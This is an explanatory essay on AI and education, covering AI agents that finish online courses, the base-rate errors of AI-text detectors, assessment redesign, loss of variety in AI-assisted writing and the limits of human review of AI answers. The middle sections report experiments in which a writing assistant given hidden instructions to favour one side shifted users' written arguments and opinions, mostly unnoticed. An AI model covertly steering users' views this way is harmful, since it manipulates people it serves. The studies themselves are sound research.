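An *AI agent*, a model that can operate a browser and other software by itself, can paste in the question and hand in the answer, which a student using a chatbot still has to do herself. In 2026 the journal *Nature* reported a test by Lixiang Yan, an education researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who had used agentic AI to set up an online course. Yan found that the AI could complete every assignment, answer the questions and join the discussions without a student, and concluded that learners "don't need to use their brains at all", according to Zhang (2026), in *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the *Nature* report.

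This was one teacher's test of his own course, so it doesn't show how many courses an agent could pass. But other teachers have had similar results. *Agentic AI*, a set of slides by a physics instructor, describes an agent that took an exam in a third-semester course, "aced it", and submitted a research paper with five real journal references. Mills, in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, describes an AI browser that immediately started on the quizzes in a test account. By 2026, agents could do all the assignments in Kästner's course. A committee at MIT (2026) concluded that AI can give credible answers to almost any written assignment in the institute's undergraduate curriculum.

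Some American students already hand entire online courses to AI agents and spend the time on their phones or playing games, according to ITHome's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report.

Online teachers often treat quiz attempts, forum posts and time spent on the course website as signs that a student is keeping up. An AI agent can produce all of these. In a course with no supervised work, a teacher may therefore have no evidence that she can be sure came from the student. TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), guidance from Australia's higher education regulator, recommends looking carefully at degrees that depend on fully online assessment.

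### Why a good detector still accuses innocent students

If teachers could tell which essays AI had written, they could keep their current assignments. *AI-text detectors* are programs that estimate from a text's wording whether an AI model wrote it. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 90 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of the essays that students wrote themselves.

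| | If 200 essays are AI-written | If 20 essays are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Students' own essays flagged | 8 | about 10 |
| Share of flagged essays that are innocent | about 4% | about 35% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but when few students cheat, there are few real cases to find and many innocent essays that might be flagged by mistake. In the right-hand column, a flagged student is about 65 percent likely to be guilty, not 99 percent as a teacher might infer from the 1 percent false-alarm rate. Flags are least reliable in classes where the fewest students cheat, and teachers don't usually know how many of their students do.

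The rates in this example are illustrative. A school would need the real rates for its own students, and these may differ between groups. If the detector flagged 5 percent of honest essays by students writing in a second language, and 2 percent of that group's essays were AI-written, about 73 percent of the group's flagged essays would be honest.

False alarms also add up for each student. Even at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a student who honestly writes 40 essays during a degree would have about a one in three chance of being falsely accused at least once, if the errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style sets off the detector once is likely to set it off again. Fewer students would then be falsely accused, but some of them would be accused repeatedly.

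It is also unclear what a detector should count as AI-written. China Youth Daily's *AI让论文更好写，学术诚信如何“不掉链子”* (2026) quotes E Haihong, a computer scientist in Beijing, who wants to distinguish text written by a person and edited by AI, text written by AI and edited by a person, and text AI produced in one go. A single score does not separate these categories. Li Tong, a professor at Renmin University, remembers a student with a score of 70 percent who asked which sentence was AI's and what the evidence was. Li treats detector results only as a reference. Gao Yandong, a policy researcher, said any punishment requires sufficient evidence and a chance for the accused to defend themselves.

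TEQSA calls it "all but impossible" to detect AI use in assessments with certainty, and MIT's committee describes detection software as quite unreliable. Instructors told the committee that policing AI use was damaging their relationships with students, while students feared false accusations. A flag from detection software might justify asking a student about her essay, but it is much too weak to justify failing her.

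### Supervised exams and writing in class

Supervision directly addresses who did the work, as the contrast between proctored and unsupervised ALEKS tests showed. A closed-book exam measures what a student can do unaided in an hour or two.

Many MIT instructors have given exams more weight or asked students to write and code in class. MIT's committee warns that these changes leave less time for careful thought and give students less reason to put effort into long problem sets and projects, through which they learn the most difficult material. An essay written in class shows whether a student can put together an argument by herself, but not whether she can find good sources or notice a week later that her second section contradicts the first.

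Frequent small tests avoid basing a student's whole grade on one exam. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes replacing lectures with weekly closed-book tests. Writing and marking so many tests is a lot of work, so AI agents draft the tests and study sheets, other agents criticise the drafts, and the instructor reviews everything before students see it. The Bjorks found that regular testing also helps people remember. But this approach works better for material that a teacher can divide into weekly pieces than for a long project.

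Students are harder to supervise when they take tests at home. Some institutions monitor them with software, which raises privacy problems. The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* explains that the European Union's AI Act classes such systems as high-risk and bans emotion recognition in education.

Teachers who rely on exams must also decide what to do about homework. Richard Borcherds, a Berkeley mathematician and Fields medallist, now gives credit for handing it in on time, whether or not the answers are right. Borcherds argues that marking homework for correctness encourages students to use AI and penalises honest ones, Greenwood reports. The new rule doesn't make students practise, and they can still get credit for an AI's solution, but using AI no longer earns them more credit than a classmate who makes honest mistakes. Borcherds admits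 that it is "not a very good system".

### Asking students to explain their work

A student could do an assignment at home, with AI if she likes, and then answer questions about it in person. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) combines such interviews with AI-free coding quizzes in class. Before the interview, Engelhardt removes the comments from the student's program, because AI models write many comments explaining what each part of the code does, and the student could read them aloud.

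A student can also memorise an AI's explanation of the solution. She learns more this way than by copying, but following a solution is easier than finding one. A good examiner therefore changes the problem. The best rectangle for the fence has a side of 20 metres along the wall, so the examiner could ask what happens if the wall is only 15 metres long. A student who understands the solution will see that her rectangle no longer fits, even if she needs a minute to find a better one.

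The main drawback of these conversations is the staff time they take. In a class of 170, one 15-minute conversation with each student takes more than 42 hours, before any preparation or marking. Engelhardt designed the method for small classes, but Kästner uses conversations with teaching assistants in a much larger course, along with exams and a video demonstration. He says that some of these changes go against teaching practices that research supports, and that he made them anyway.

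Oral exams can also reward confidence. A student who is nervous or working in a second language may understand the material but explain it badly. Some examiners may also ask harder questions than others. A written list of questions and marking criteria would make the exams more consistent, but if every student gets the same questions, students examined later can find out what they are from those who went first.

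### Drafts, logs and declarations

Some teachers ask to see how the work developed. *Agentivism* (2026), a proposed theory of learning with AI, argues that valid assessment now needs evidence of the process, such as how a student revised and justified her choices, whether she checked her sources and what she can later reproduce with less help. A draft with a bad argument, followed by one with a better argument and a note explaining the change, is useful evidence of thinking.

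A record of the writing process is also easy to fake. An agent that can complete an online course can presumably write a clumsy first draft and improve it in stages, and a student can type out an AI's essay slowly enough to produce a convincing editing history. Reading every draft takes time, and recording every keystroke is intrusive. Process records are more useful for starting a conversation with a student, or for defending one whom a detector has wrongly flagged, than for proving that a student worked alone.

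Asking students to declare how they used AI takes fewer resources, but it depends on their honesty, and students who expect to lose marks for admitting AI use have a good reason to say nothing. Declarations work better when the teacher makes clear what is allowed. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) passes on the committee's recommendation that every class post a clear policy and explain the reasons for it. An explanation might persuade some students who would ignore a bare prohibition, but a teacher still can't check whether a student working at home used AI only for brainstorming. TEQSA says that in most cases, allowing any AI use effectively allows AI to do the whole task.

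### Grading what the student adds

Other teachers accept that AI can do the assignment and grade what students can do with it. The 2026 version of an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell has no exams, and the instructor encourages students to use AI in all their work. According to *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026), the only restriction is that students must write their reflections in their own voice, though AI may write code. The students asked what the course was for if AI could do the work. The rule on reflections seems to be the instructor's main protection against students substituting AI's work for their own, but it is hard to enforce because AI can also write a convincing reflection.

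*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes a more demanding approach, in which the teacher first records how well AI does on the assignment, then grades students on what they add. Suppose students have to write a program that plans delivery routes, and the teacher's AI gets the total distance down to 500 kilometres. A student who also reaches 500 may have simply submitted an AI's work, while one who reaches 470 has probably contributed something.

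For this to be fair, the teacher has to record the model, its instructions, its tools, its computing time and the date. Students can have an agent write, test and revise a program many times. The proposal requires the teacher's AI to use the same kind of loop, because otherwise a student could get credit just for letting her agent run longer.

This method rewards judgement where there is room to improve on AI. A beginner may learn a great deal and still add nothing to what AI can do, so the method suits introductory courses poorly. A student who pays for a newer model can also beat the recorded result without thinking harder, and the teacher has to record a new result whenever better models appear.

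### Separating supervised work from open work in Australia

No single kind of assessment serves every purpose, so some universities now divide their assessments into two groups. The University of New England, in Australia, planned to do so from the first trimester of 2026, and its *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA* calls the groups "lanes". In "assured" tasks, the university controls who does the work and which materials they can use. In "learning" tasks, it does not control the materials, and staff cannot prohibit or restrict AI.

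The advantage is that the university makes no rule it can't enforce. Honest students don't lose out by obeying a ban that their classmates ignore, and teachers can design the open tasks assuming that everyone has AI.

TEQSA describes similar arrangements and lets universities choose between them. One option is to include at least one secure task in every subject, such as an oral presentation, an in-class task or a supervised practical. Students must pass the secure task to pass the subject. Universities can introduce this quickly, but dozens of teachers must each design and run a task that is actually secure.

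Another option is to plan assessment across a whole degree, with fewer supervised checks, placed at important points. TEQSA thinks this could eventually be more valid and use resources better. It fits professional degrees with a fixed sequence of courses, but it has few successful examples in degrees where students choose most of their subjects. A student who has outsourced her work might also get a long way into the degree before anyone notices. A third option combines the two, for example by planning assessment jointly within a major and keeping secure tasks in individual subjects elsewhere.

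Requiring students to pass a secure task prevents them from passing the course on AI work alone, but AI can still raise their final grades. If the secure task counts for 40 percent of the grade and a student barely passes it with 50, she can finish with 77 by scoring 95 on open work that AI did for her. Giving the secure task more weight would reduce this problem but bring back the drawbacks of relying on exams.

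TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator, has put increasing pressure on universities to decide how to respond to AI. The University of Sydney's *Navigating AI in Higher Education* reports that in May 2025 TEQSA announced it would move from advising universities about the risks of AI to regulating them, starting in 2026.

### Unaided ability or skill with AI

The choice of format reflects a disagreement about what schools should test. The best argument for testing unaided ability is Lodge and Loble's, that people need their own knowledge to judge an AI's answer. Testing without AI also keeps a student's score from depending partly on the model and on whether the student can afford the best one. The argument for unaided testing is strongest for beginners. MIT's committee contrasts first-year students, who are still building basic skills and judgement, with doctoral students who use AI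 to speed up a literature review in a field they know well.

On the other side, most graduates will have AI at work, so an exam without it tests them in a situation they may rarely face. TEQSA's *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (2023) argued that AI changes what is worth assessing, which includes the ability to use AI tools. MIT's committee asks whether most MIT students still need to write complex programs by hand. It also reports that students in an advanced software engineering class can now build something close to a commercial product in one term, which a two-hour exam could not assess.

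How to assess students depends largely on whether a person has to be able to do a task in order to check it. Engelhardt argues that what learners need to know has changed little. In this view, they still have to understand what a method does, its inputs and outputs, and whether a result makes sense, but checking now matters more than writing the code. A teacher could test students' ability to check work by giving them, in a room without AI, an AI's solution to the fence problem that leaves out one of the sides and asking them to find the error.

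Researchers could also give the same students an ordinary exam and a test of how well they catch AI errors. If the exam scores predicted the other scores well, schools could keep testing unaided ability and learn a good deal about error-catching too. Otherwise, schools would need to test the two separately.

Timed exams can also be unfair because they measure speed as well as knowledge. A student with dyslexia or chronic pain may know the material and still run out of time. Extra time helps, but less so for a student whose condition varies a lot from day to day. TEQSA warns that universities may return to timed exams because they are familiar and secure, and so worsen existing inequities.

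AI can also help disabled students show what they know, for instance by reading questions aloud or turning speech into text. A complete ban could take away a tool that a student depends on. The usual principle is to allow a tool unless it does what the test measures, so dictation software is fine in a history exam but not in a spelling test. This principle is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots, since a chatbot that reads a question aloud can also answer it. Schools could instead provide software that only reads aloud or takes dictation.

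Replacing written exams with oral ones would help some of these students and harm others, such as those who stammer. Letting students choose between formats seems fairer, and TEQSA's secure tasks can take several forms. But teachers would then have to make the oral and written exams about equally hard, which is difficult even without AI.

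## Writing, originality and the sense of authorship

Dictation software types what a student says, so few would doubt that the essay is hers. A chatbot might correct her spelling, but it might also supply an argument or make her opinion sound firmer than it is. People who ask whether the essay is authentic can be asking whether the ideas are her own, whether the words are her own, or whether the text says what she actually thinks.

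AI can affect each of these separately. Suppose a student is writing an essay on whether her town should close its main street to cars. She might ask a chatbot for arguments and then write the essay herself, so that the ideas come from the chatbot. She might instead list her own arguments and have the chatbot turn them into prose. Or she might write in a full draft that closing the street would probably help the cafés, and ask the chatbot to improve it. If the chatbot changes this to a claim that the closure is essential to the local economy, the essay no longer expresses her view, even though the ideas and most of the words are still hers.

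An essay can express a writer's own views even if she came up with neither the ideas nor the words. She might read an AI model's argument, check it against what she knows and end up believing it. People get many of their opinions from books and friends in much the same way. But if the essay is for a class that teaches students to find arguments, she has skipped the exercise. Scientific journals also have their own rules on AI text.

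### How better essays can be more alike

Now suppose all thirty students in the class ask a chatbot for arguments. A language model tends to produce likely answers, so students who ask similar questions will get similar lists, perhaps cleaner air, safer crossings and more customers for the cafés. Such a list helps a student who had thought only of traffic noise, and it may improve every essay while leaving the class as a whole with fewer ideas. Without it, one student might have written about her grandfather, who can't walk far from the car, and another about fire engines.

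A teacher can't see this by marking essays one at a time, so researchers compare the essays with each other. They usually use a language model to turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and few of them have a simple meaning. A simplified embedding might have just two numbers, the first for how much a story is about the sea and the second for how much it is about family. Story A gets (3, 4), story B gets (4, 3) and story C, which is all about the sea, gets (5, 0).

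The usual measure is *cosine similarity*. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add the results, and divide by the lengths of the two lists. Each of these lists has a length of 5, since √(3² + 4²) = 5, so for stories A and B:

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96

A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. The distance between two texts is 1 minus their similarity, which is 0.04 for A and B. A and C score 0.60, and B and C score 0.80, so the average for the three pairs is 0.79. If the writer of C then takes an AI model's suggestion to add a family quarrel, her story's list might become (4, 3). The new story may well be better, but it scores 1.00 with B and 0.96 with A, which raises the average to 0.97.

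Scores from different embedding models are not comparable. A high score also doesn't tell you whether two texts share ideas or only phrasing.

### Short stories with ideas from GPT-4

Doshi and Hauser (2024) report the best-known early experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote without AI, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

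Access to one idea raised ratings of a story's novelty by 5.4 percent, and access to five raised them by 8.1 percent. Ratings of usefulness, meaning roughly how suitable and publishable a story was, rose by 3.7 percent with one idea and 9.0 percent with five. Creativity was measured by asking writers to list ten words as different from each other as possible. The less creative writers gained most, while the most creative hardly gained at all.

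Doshi and Hauser then measured how similar each story's embedding was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity was 0.87 points higher when writers had access to one AI-generated idea and 0.72 points higher when they had access to five. Chance alone would rarely produce either difference, but it is hard to say whether they are large. Doshi and Hauser point out that they equal 11 and 9 percent of the range of scores among stories written without AI, but that range is a weak basis for comparison because it depends entirely on the two most extreme stories. A person reading the stories in a row might not notice the difference.

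Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5 percent closer to GPT-4's ideas than stories by writers without it, which fits the explanation based on shared suggestions. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

### Ways to keep the variety

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes two other studies with similar results. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that ideas people generated with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas from people brainstorming without it. Moon, Green and Kushlev found that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. Because GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, the second result suggests how much variety a class might lose if every student had AI write the whole essay. The loss would probably be much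 smaller if students only asked for help.

Unlike some other experiments, Contractor and Reyes's study at Middlebury College found that AI-assisted essays were no more alike than those written without AI, perhaps because all the students had started from the same introductory text.

How people get ideas from AI also seems to affect how varied their stories are. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having a model write 300 plots using ten different personas. Writers who received these plots produced stories that were about as varied as those written without AI. The paper suggests that the earlier loss of variety may have come from giving everyone the same kind of prompt.

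Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, studied writing with two AI assistants instead of one. Participants wrote a short argumentative essay and a short creative one. Some had no AI, some had either Claude or ChatGPT comment on their drafts, and others had both, each with its own role, such as raising counterarguments or checking the evidence. To compare ideas separately from phrasing, the researchers had a language model extract three to five key points from each essay, then compared those points.

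The average similarity between ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Having one assistant made ideas slightly but significantly more alike, even though the assistants gave only brief comments. The difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065), so the experiment does not establish that a second assistant preserves variety. It also cannot separate the effect of a second model from the effect of assigning roles. People with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

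*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that the evidence so far covers only a few fixed combinations of assistants, tasks and users. A loss of variety is common in these experiments but often small. Varied prompts may prevent it, though that is little help when a whole class pastes in the same essay question.

### Brain recordings at MIT

A student who gets an essay from AI may also feel that it isn't really hers, and remember little of it. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* with 54 participants from universities around Boston. One group of 18 wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine, and the third with no tools. Each participant wrote three essays in separate sessions, always under the same condition, and had 20 minutes per essay to answer an SAT-style question, such as whether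 we should always think before we speak.

The ChatGPT group had more trouble quoting from their own essays afterwards and felt the least ownership of them. The researchers also used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage changes at the scalp, to calculate *connectivity*, or how strongly the signals at different electrodes are related. Overall, connectivity was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group.

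In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the beginning. Kosmyna and colleagues call this kind of lingering deficit "cognitive debt".

The fourth session is the weakest part of the study, although the idea of a lasting negative effect depends on it. Some of the 18 participants stopped using ChatGPT and the others started using it, and all of them wrote about a topic they had already written about. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the neuroscientist Adam Green notes that rewriting an essay may draw on different mental resources from writing a new one. He also points out that connectivity increased in the people who switched to ChatGPT, the opposite of what one would expect if AI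 simply reduced mental effort. The study had no group that wrote on a familiar topic with its usual tool, which would have helped to separate the effect of switching from the effect of practice.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study like this would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They add that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they corrected for chance findings.

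Even with more participants, connectivity would be hard to interpret. Kosmyna says in the Scientific American article, which first appeared in *Nature*, that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, since it can mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. Stanković and colleagues also explain that a "significant connection" in the study was one that was stronger in one group than in another. So counting these connections doesn't show how active anyone's brain was. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the group without tools.

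The memory results are easier to believe because they fit the Bjorks' point that people remember best what they produce themselves. The search group could quote their essays about as well as the group without tools, so outside help does not always weaken memory. However, Stanković and colleagues say that quoting a sentence is a poor test of whether someone understood the argument.

The lower sense of ownership may be accurate, because people who let ChatGPT write part of an essay wrote less of it themselves. It would be more worrying if people felt a text was entirely theirs when an AI model had steered it.

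### Suggestions that shift the writer's opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, found that a writing assistant that favors one side of an issue can shift its users' opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant, running on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for about a second and a half, and they could accept its suggestions with a key press. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to some of these participants that social media is good for society and to the rest that it is bad.

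Independent judges then labelled each sentence without using AI. Compared with the control group, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. The effect was larger among people who rushed, but those who spent four to six minutes on the post also shifted.

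The participants' own opinions seem to have moved too. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group, a shift of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant produced a shift of 0.19 SD in the other direction, so merely having an assistant can't explain the result.

When the assistant's suggestions matched people's views, only 10 percent noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent when the suggestions opposed their views. Most people did not think the assistant had affected their argument.

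The experiment shows what a deliberately biased assistant can do, but ordinary assistants may not usually have the same effect. The survey came within minutes of the writing, so the change in opinion may not have lasted. Some participants may also have changed their minds because they read a good argument, which is a respectable way to form an opinion. But people usually know when they are reading an argument for one side, and most of these participants did not notice that the assistant was biased.

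In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence works. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant, showing them a replay of the session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say, so they began judging the assistant's next point instead of thinking of their own. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing.

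The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. Checking whether she agrees with a suggestion protects a writer from claims she thinks are false, but it doesn't recover the point she would have made if she had thought for another minute. The ideas may therefore come from the assistant even if she writes every word herself.

In the logs, topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the essay, even in the parts people wrote themselves. Some of that correlation probably reflects people's influence on the suggestions, since the assistant continued what they had already written. Jakesch and colleagues' random assignment is better evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote.

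### How readers see the writer

Ordinary assistants can also change what readers infer about a writer from a text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version based on the person's paragraph, a list of their reasons, or only a rating of how much they agreed with the proposal. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved.

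Writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points) when they used AI. They also seemed more alike, partly because AI most changed how weaker writing came across. It made writers who had seemed unsure of themselves sound much more confident, but made little difference to those who already sounded confident. These distortions were about half as large when the model had the writer's full paragraph.

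The writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, yet they edited the AI version only 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. In a follow-up experiment, warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on either choice. The warning was general, so perhaps each writer assumed her own paragraph was fine.

Developers could reduce the problem, but their assistants might become less popular. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not help. Röttger and colleagues had more success when they generated several versions and used models trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent position. This cut the exaggeration by about 55 percent, but writers then preferred the AI version in only 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent. The less extreme versions also sounded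 less clear and confident, qualities that writers had liked.

### The case for help with writing

These results also support an argument in favour of AI. When writers preferred the AI version, just over half said it was because it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. Röttger and colleagues measure distortion against what a person wrote unaided, but that paragraph may have been a poor account of her views. If she is sure of something but writes about it timidly, a more confident version represents her view more accurately.

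This matters most for people who find writing hard. A Brazilian engineer may know exactly how to explain in Portuguese why a bridge worries her, but manage only "the bridge is not good" in English. Those words are her own, but they leave out most of what she thinks. An AI model could turn her Portuguese explanation into precise English, and the ideas would still be hers. She would also face less prejudice from readers who take imperfect English as a sign of poor reasoning. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, AI roughly quadrupled the odds that readers thought a writer was a native English speaker.

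A student with dyslexia may avoid the words she would use in conversation because she can't spell them. Someone who types with eye movements may need suggested phrases to finish a thought before the conversation moves on. If these writers had to choose every word themselves, their texts would often be less faithful to what they mean.

Writers working in a second language may also be at greater risk from the assistant. If every word takes effort, it is tempting to accept a suggestion that is nearly right, and they may not notice that the assistant has changed "worried" to "alarmed". They could ask for a translation back into their own language, preferably from a different model, and check whether it still says what they meant.

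Defenders of AI can also point out that writers have always had help. Politicians use speechwriters, students learn by imitating good essays, and few people think a novel is any less its author's because an editor cut a chapter. This is a good reply to the view that an authentic text must contain only the writer's own words. It is less convincing about ideas and opinions, because a careful editor asks the author whether a change is what she meant, whereas the assistants in these experiments usually offered new text without asking.

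Human editors also make texts more alike, for example when a newspaper enforces a strict house style. But each newspaper has its own editors, while hundreds of millions of people now write with AI. Switching to a different assistant may not help much, since Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT mostly shifted readers' impressions in the same direction.

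## Solving problems jointly with AI

A writer can at least ask herself whether an AI's sentence expresses what she means. People who use AI to solve a problem with a right answer have to judge whether the AI's answer is correct, even though they may have asked because they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

*Complementarity*, which some researchers call synergy, means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. An AI can help a person a great deal without meeting this standard. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 percent of cases correctly alone and 80 percent with the help of an AI that gets 85 percent right by itself. More patients would be diagnosed correctly if she always accepted the AI's diagnosis.

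### When checking the AI's answers helps

Suppose an AI model answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a person replaces the answers she thinks are wrong. She may correct some of the 150 errors, but she may also replace some of the 850 correct answers with wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a paper on AI majority votes, calls the corrections rescues and the new errors regressions. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of questions.

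Let p be the share of answers the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and d the share of its correct answers that she overturns. Her review improves accuracy if

(1 − p) × c > p × d, which is the same as c/d > p/(1 − p)

A person who reviews an AI's answers improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers she corrects is more than p/(1 − p) times the share of correct answers she overturns, where p is the AI's accuracy. For an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, this threshold is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. For an AI that is right 97 percent of the time, it is about 32.

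The table shows a reviewer who corrects 40 percent of errors and overturns 4 percent of correct answers, a ratio of 10.

| Out of 1,000 answers | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she corrects | 60 of 150 | 12 of 30 |
| Correct answers she spoils | 34 of 850 | about 39 of 970 |
| Accuracy after her review | 87.6% | 94.3% |

A reviewer with the same skill adds 2.6 points when checking the weaker model but subtracts 2.7 points when checking the stronger one. With the stronger model, a reviewer who overturns more than about 3 percent of the correct answers makes the results worse, even if she catches every error.

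As models improve, a person who keeps reviewing the same way will eventually make the results worse. The most she could improve them also shrinks, from 15 points to 3. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, points out that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so she may also catch a smaller share of the errors as they become rarer.

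This calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second scan, a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having.

It also assumes that she reviews every answer. Suppose all 30 of the better model's errors are among 100 answers it marks as uncertain. It is right on only 70 percent of those, so she needs a ratio of just 2.3, and she can leave the other 900 alone. Whether people can still improve accuracy therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone can tell in advance where the AI is likely to be wrong.

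### Average results, old and new

The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. On average, the combination did 0.64 SD better than people alone but 0.23 SD worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

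Tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options showed a loss of 0.27 SD, while tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19 SD. The gain could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may be better at supplying, with routine detail that AI can fill in.

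The result also depended on which partner was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 SD better than people alone. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 SD worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. On classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, less than the 73 percent they would have scored by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it.

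Most of those experiments used older systems that classify or predict, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of October 2026. They found much the same pattern: people with AI did 0.53 SD better than people alone, but 0.35 SD worse than the better of the two working alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The loss looks larger than in the 2024 analysis, but both estimates are too uncertain to say that it has grown.

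AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. The age of the evidence is probably a bigger problem. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take a long time to publish, so most probably tested models much weaker than today's.

The comparison with the better partner is also slightly unfair to the pairs. The higher-scoring partner in an experiment may have been partly lucky, and outside experiments people often don't know in advance which partner is better. But a loss of 0.35 SD is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

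Pairs did better in both respects when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This is only a correlation across experiments, but it fits the arithmetic above. A person can contribute by doing a part of the job that the AI does badly, without having to find a few errors among hundreds of correct answers.

### Finding the errors that people could correct

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how much people could add to an AI model's performance. They gave the same questions on science, fact-checking, long texts and spotting deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model answered 68.9 percent of the questions correctly, while the people's majority answer was correct for 49.9 percent.

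On 8.9 percent of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always knew which answer to pick could therefore have reached about 78 percent accuracy. Using the human answer when the model's confidence was low raised accuracy only to 69.3 percent. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence gave little indication of which questions to leave to people.

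Xu and colleagues then took the questions the model was least confident about and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7 percent. But they improved mostly when one of the suggestions was right, and hardly got better at overruling the model when it was wrong.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found more room for improvement in a larger set of 3,957 items. The AI alone got 65.3 percent right, and always choosing the better answer between the AI's and a human committee's would have raised that to 78.0 percent. None of the methods tested consistently reached that level, and people who saw AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors than people who worked without it.

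Some of this apparent potential is probably not real. On multiple-choice questions, people sometimes guess correctly, and no method could identify which guesses to trust. The participants in Xu and colleagues' study were also not experts, and experts might know better when they are right.

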